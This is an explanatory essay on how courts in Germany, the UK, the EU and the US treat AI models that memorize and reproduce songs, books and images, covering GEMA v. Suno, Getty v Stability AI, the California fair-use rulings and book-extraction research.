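The federal appeals court in New York has ruled both ways on non-verbatim copying. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued over a film that shared her play's premise, in which the children of a Jewish family and an Irish family marry in secret. The court found no infringement because the film had taken only the theme and some stock characters. In *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), the court ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* because the guide retold the episodes in so much detail that it had taken protected expression.

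Judge Learned Hand explained in *Nichols* that a description of a play becomes more general as it leaves out more of what happens. At some point it contains only an idea, but Hand thought nobody could ever fix where. For *To Kill a Mockingbird*, "a lawyer defends an innocent man in a prejudiced town" is clearly an idea. A retelling that includes Scout, the trial, Tom Robinson's death and Boo Radley's rescue of the children, all in the book's order, is much closer to expression.

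Looser tests of memorization look for similarities in plot or premise rather than wording. A more general resemblance is weaker evidence that the model memorized the work, and it is also less likely to involve anything protected by copyright.

### Substantial similarity

A copyright plaintiff in the United States has to prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts.

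To prove copying, plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share details unlikely to arise by coincidence. Someone who writes the same lines independently has not infringed. Memorization researchers test for something similar, and their controls are just as useful in court. If models that never trained on a novel also write scenes like those in it, such scenes are poor evidence that another model copied the novel.

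Substantial similarity is a judgement about how much protected expression was copied. Courts usually ask how the two works would strike an ordinary reader or listener, and disregard facts, stock scenes and anything the original author borrowed.

Researchers hesitate to say that a model memorized a novel if it could have learned the plot from a study guide. Under copyright law, however, indirect copying is still copying, so the study guide is no defence if the model learned protected parts of the novel from it.

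### Six songs in Munich

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on outputs that resembled songs without matching them exactly. GEMA, a German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, had sued Suno over "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), an account of the judgment by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the dispute concerned melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement but not lyrics. Nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the songs.

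GEMA's employees and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, a musical style and a title, with no instructions about the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated the same prompt for each song. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, they used 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and 14, 12, 8 and 4 for the others.

The judges made their own comparison of the outputs and the songs. They refused Suno's request for an expert because they counted themselves among the listeners whose impression mattered. They compared bass figures, upbeats and intervals, and found, for example, that one output had a minor sixth where the original has a major sixth, a semitone wider. They concluded that such changes did not stop a listener from hearing the original. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), the court had no doubt that the songs were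 recognizable in the outputs.

Suno could not escape liability by calling the outputs adaptations, because the court held that under German law any adaptation fixed in material form is also a reproduction. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether each output was a copy or an adaptation.

The court inferred that the model had memorized the songs by comparing the training data with the outputs of simple prompts. A researcher would also want a control. GEMA documented the most similar of 176 outputs, which makes a coincidental match more likely than in a single attempt. Lyrics also constrain a melody, since the notes have to fit the syllables. Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. If each of the 12 notes in a phrase had only three plausible pitches, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 possible melodies, and 176 random attempts would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a particular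 one. The true chance is higher, because pop melodies follow conventions and the court accepted near matches. A researcher could measure that chance by entering the lyrics of songs that Suno had not trained on, keeping the best of 176 outputs, and asking listeners whether they recognize the tune.

Suno argued that GEMA's prompts were complex and deliberately aimed at infringement, so the user was responsible. The court called the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the outputs to Suno's training data and model design. The court's argument is stronger for the melody, because nothing in the prompts described it. Suno has a stronger argument about how often the problem arises in practice, since most users don't enter a famous song's title and full lyrics together.

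The high number of attempts helped Suno on one claim. The right of making a work available to the public requires that people can get the work at a time they choose, and the court held that needing up to 176 identical prompts did not meet this condition. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public.

The court banned Suno from storing the songs in its model and from offering that model in Germany, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered Suno to disclose revenue and pay damages, but has not yet set the amount. The judgment is not final. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had trained its models "to create new songs, not reproduce existing ones", and that it was considering an appeal (*Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*). The deadline to appeal had not passed by 7 September, according to The Freelance's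 *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

### Is a model like an MP3 file?

The Munich court treated the memorized songs as reproductions inside the model and compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files. These formats are lossy, meaning they discard some of the original data. An MP3 file leaves out details that listeners are unlikely to notice, but a player can still rebuild a recognizable recording from the rest, and few people would deny that the file is a copy of the song.

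The court applied this reasoning to Suno. Suno's software had cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and turned them into tokens, which also discards detail. Training then fixed the songs as probabilities. The court held that this was enough, because people can hear the works with the help of the generator. It also noted that the model itself is deterministic and that randomness enters only at the sampling step, which is technically correct. This answers the objection that a work cannot be in the model if it comes out only some of the time.

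The same court had already ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025, in a case GEMA brought over song lyrics. According to Raue (2026), the law firm that represents GEMA against Suno, the court held that memorized lyrics in a model can amount to a reproduction. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could output close imitations of the lyrics, and the court used the comparison with lossy files there too. OpenAI has appealed.

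In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google said that there was no copy of the training data in the model. The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) quotes both statements and argues that the research on memorization has disproved them.

Each side is right about some works. Comparing a model to a JPEG is accurate for the few images that the model reproduces from almost any random seed, but not for most of its training images. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them. That is a ratio of 50,000 to 1, while a JPEG typically shrinks a photograph by a factor of about ten. A model cannot hold recognizable copies of all its training images at that ratio. The Munich judges accepted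 a similar limit when they wrote, "Not all models memorize their training data."

The comparison also decided whether Suno could use the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. The court held that keeping a song in the weights is not analysis, and that Suno had no lawful access anyway because it had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to copy the recordings. If higher courts accept the first point, a developer could infringe whenever its model memorizes a work, even one it accessed lawfully.

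### The contrary finding in London

A week before the ruling against OpenAI, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Justice Joanna Smith found that by the end of training, "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Getty's case did not test this finding, because Getty did not argue that the model stored its pictures. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and had dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It still claimed that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains Getty's argument that the model was an infringing copy even if it did not store the pictures, because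 making the weights in the UK would have infringed. The judge disagreed, and Getty won permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 10 November 2026.

The Freelance describes the Munich and London rulings as directly contradictory. They do conflict on the general question of whether weights can contain works, but the two courts had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA showed the judges recognizable outputs of specific songs. The London finding concerns Getty's pictures and does not establish that Stable Diffusion stores nothing, since researchers have made it reproduce dozens of training images.

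The EU's highest court may leave the question open. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised it on *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher claimed that Google had trained on its news articles and that Gemini had reproduced them in its answers. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he advised rejecting the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

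The rest of the opinion concerns answers that Gemini writes from articles it retrieves from the web. It does not involve memorization, but it is still relevant to altered outputs. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), facts remain free to use under Szpunar's approach, but an answer can infringe if it lets readers skip the article. The court does not have to follow the opinion.

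### Fair use and the size of the copy

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market. In June 2025, two California judges ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use. Both rulings depended partly on what the models reproduced.

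In the Meta case, the judge relied on expert testimony that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The Atlantic argues, with good support, that later research contradicts this. Ta-Nehisi Coates was one of the plaintiffs, and Llama 3.1 70B has since produced more than 10,000 words of his essay "The Case for Reparations", about two-thirds of it, when given its opening sentence. The matched comparison with later books also found many memorized passages from Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

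In the Anthropic case, the judge accepted that Claude had memorized significant portions of books, but the authors had not claimed that any output infringed. The judge said the outcome would have been different if they had. Neither ruling therefore decides what happens when a plaintiff proves that a model outputs a protected work. Anthropic later settled a separate part of the case, over pirated books, at about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 titles.

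The Munich court addressed that question under US law because Suno had trained its model in the United States. It found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno, and distinguished both California rulings because GEMA had shown recognizable outputs. On market harm, it noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so the effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song. This argument is weak because the one-in-176 rate applies only to prompts that include the song's own lyrics and title. The court had better evidence in YouTube tutorials that show how to make cover versions with Suno. Its reading of fair use does not bind American judges, although it may well interest them.

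### Plot summaries in New York

The clearest US ruling so far on non-verbatim outputs came on 27 October 2025, when Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss a claim by authors suing OpenAI that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their novels. The examples included a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel in the same series. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find such outputs substantially similar to the novels because they repeat plot, characters and themes.

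At that stage of a case, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so nobody has yet found that the summaries infringe. Stein also left fair use for later.

Developers can object that if a detailed summary infringes, so do many encyclopedia entries and study guides. Authors can reply that a guide may infringe, as *Twin Peaks* held, and that a summary produced on request, at any length, competes with the book more directly than an encyclopedia entry does. The objection is strongest for short summaries, which contain little besides the premise and main events. An outline for a sequel is different because it uses the author's characters and world in a new story, and in the United States the author has the right to make or license sequels.

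The ruling matters for memorization research because word-level filters don't prevent this kind of copying. In CopyBench, for example, a filter that removed nearly all of a model's near-exact copying left its copying of events unchanged.

### Books from commercial models

In January 2026, researchers at Stanford and Yale reported how much of 13 books they could extract from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. According to The Atlantic, Claude reproduced *Frankenstein*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost in full, along with long stretches of others, such as *The Hunger Games*.

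The researchers measured this with a score called near-verbatim recall, which is the share of the book covered by long matching passages. They lined up the output with the book and joined matches separated by only small differences, so that a changed word didn't end a match. They then discarded short matches, so that scattered common phrases didn't count. For *Harry Potter*, the scores were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures don't show which model memorized the most. Developers have since replaced all four models.

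The score does not count paraphrases, and the researchers found some. *A Game of Thrones* has the sentence "Jon glimpsed a pale shape moving through the trees", and GPT-4.1 wrote of "a pale shape, slipping between the trunks". The longest run of words the two share is "a pale shape", so their BLEU score is zero. One sentence like this proves little, since many fantasy novels have pale shapes in dark woods. If a model paraphrases a whole chapter sentence by sentence, in order, it has probably both memorized the chapter and copied its expression.

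The study is strong evidence that some commercial models contained recoverable copies of whole books, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users received such text. OpenAI stresses how often this happens in its defence against *The New York Times*, which alleged that GPT-4 could reproduce dozens of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that such reproduction was a rare bug and that the *Times* had used "deceptive prompts" that included parts of the articles.

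This reply is relevant to the harm the newspaper suffered, but it is a poor answer to the claim that the model memorized the articles. If a prompt contains only the opening of an article and the model supplies the next paragraph word for word, the model has almost certainly memorized that paragraph.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical view and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract it in a straightforward way. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely result under current law, because they find little guidance in the statute or earlier cases. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these lawsuits, including Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.

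On this view, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter*, because it reproduced the book almost in full from the first few tokens. It would not contain a copy of the passages from *The Da Vinci Code* that it would produce once in 10²¹ attempts, although the matched comparison classifies them as memorized. "Atemlos durch die Nacht", which takes 176 attempts to produce, would be a hard case.

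If the model itself is an infringing copy, a court could order the developer to destroy it and train a new one, according to The Atlantic. Developers can fairly object that this would be out of proportion if a model memorized a handful of books out of millions. But authors also have a fair argument that developers have little reason to license books or prevent memorization without such a threat.

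### The legal weight of each form

The table gives a rough estimate of how copyright law would treat each form of memorization if it appeared in an output. A licence or fair use could excuse any of them.

| Form | Likely weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-verbatim passage | Strong if the passage is long | A few edits rarely matter, but short phrases have no protection |
| Translation | Strong | The right to translate belongs to the author, even though the texts share few words |
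| Melody in a new recording | Strong | The composition has its own copyright, as in the Suno case |
| Template memorization in images | Often strong | A new carpet leaves the rest of the photograph copied, but a plain background may not be protected |
| Paraphrase | Depends on length and detail | One reworded sentence is probably too little, but a reworded chapter may be enough |
| Plot and characters | Disputed | Stock elements are free, but a detailed sequence of events may not be |
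| Idea memorization | Weak | Facts and ideas are free, however the model learned them |
| Functional memorization in code | Weak | Copyright covers a program's text and some of its structure, but not what it does |

Other laws may still protect material that has a weak copyright claim. The commission rates that OLMo-3-32B reproduced are business rules, so their owner would have a stronger claim under trade-secret law than under copyright.

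### What a similarity score leaves out

A court can use a similarity score to find which outputs to examine, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone owns the matching material. US copyright in *The Great Gatsby* expired at the start of 2021, so a model can now recite the novel to American users without infringing, even though an exact-match test would give it the highest possible score for memorization. GPT-3 also reproduced open-source licences, which people are meant to copy.

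A memorization score doesn't measure how important the copied part is. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had quoted about 300 words from President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, which ran to some 200,000 words. That is about 0.15% of the book, so a score based on the share copied would be close to zero. The US Supreme Court ruled against the magazine, partly because it had taken the heart of the book.

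Edit distance also treats every change alike, whether it alters a comma or the murderer's name, though a jury would not weigh those changes equally. The five-edit limit that Cooper and colleagues use is a convention for comparing models, and no court has adopted it as a boundary between lawful and unlawful copying.

Similarity scores for music can differ widely from listeners' judgments. In the MixAudio audit, listeners dismissed about half of the matches that musicDNA had flagged. The Munich judges relied on their own hearing, which avoids this problem but makes the result harder for others to check.

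Both sides have an incentive to choose a measure that favors them. A developer will prefer exact matches of 50 tokens, which miss almost everything in the lower half of the table. A rights holder will prefer a loose score and the most similar output out of many. Simmons & Simmons expect expert evidence to be critical, and advise rights holders to show repeatable outputs without over-engineering the prompts. It would help if experts also reported every attempt, including the failures, and used the same measure to score comparable works that the model had never seen. The judge or jury could then see how far the resemblance exceeds what would be expected if the model had not seen the work, before deciding whether the author's copyright protects the copied part.
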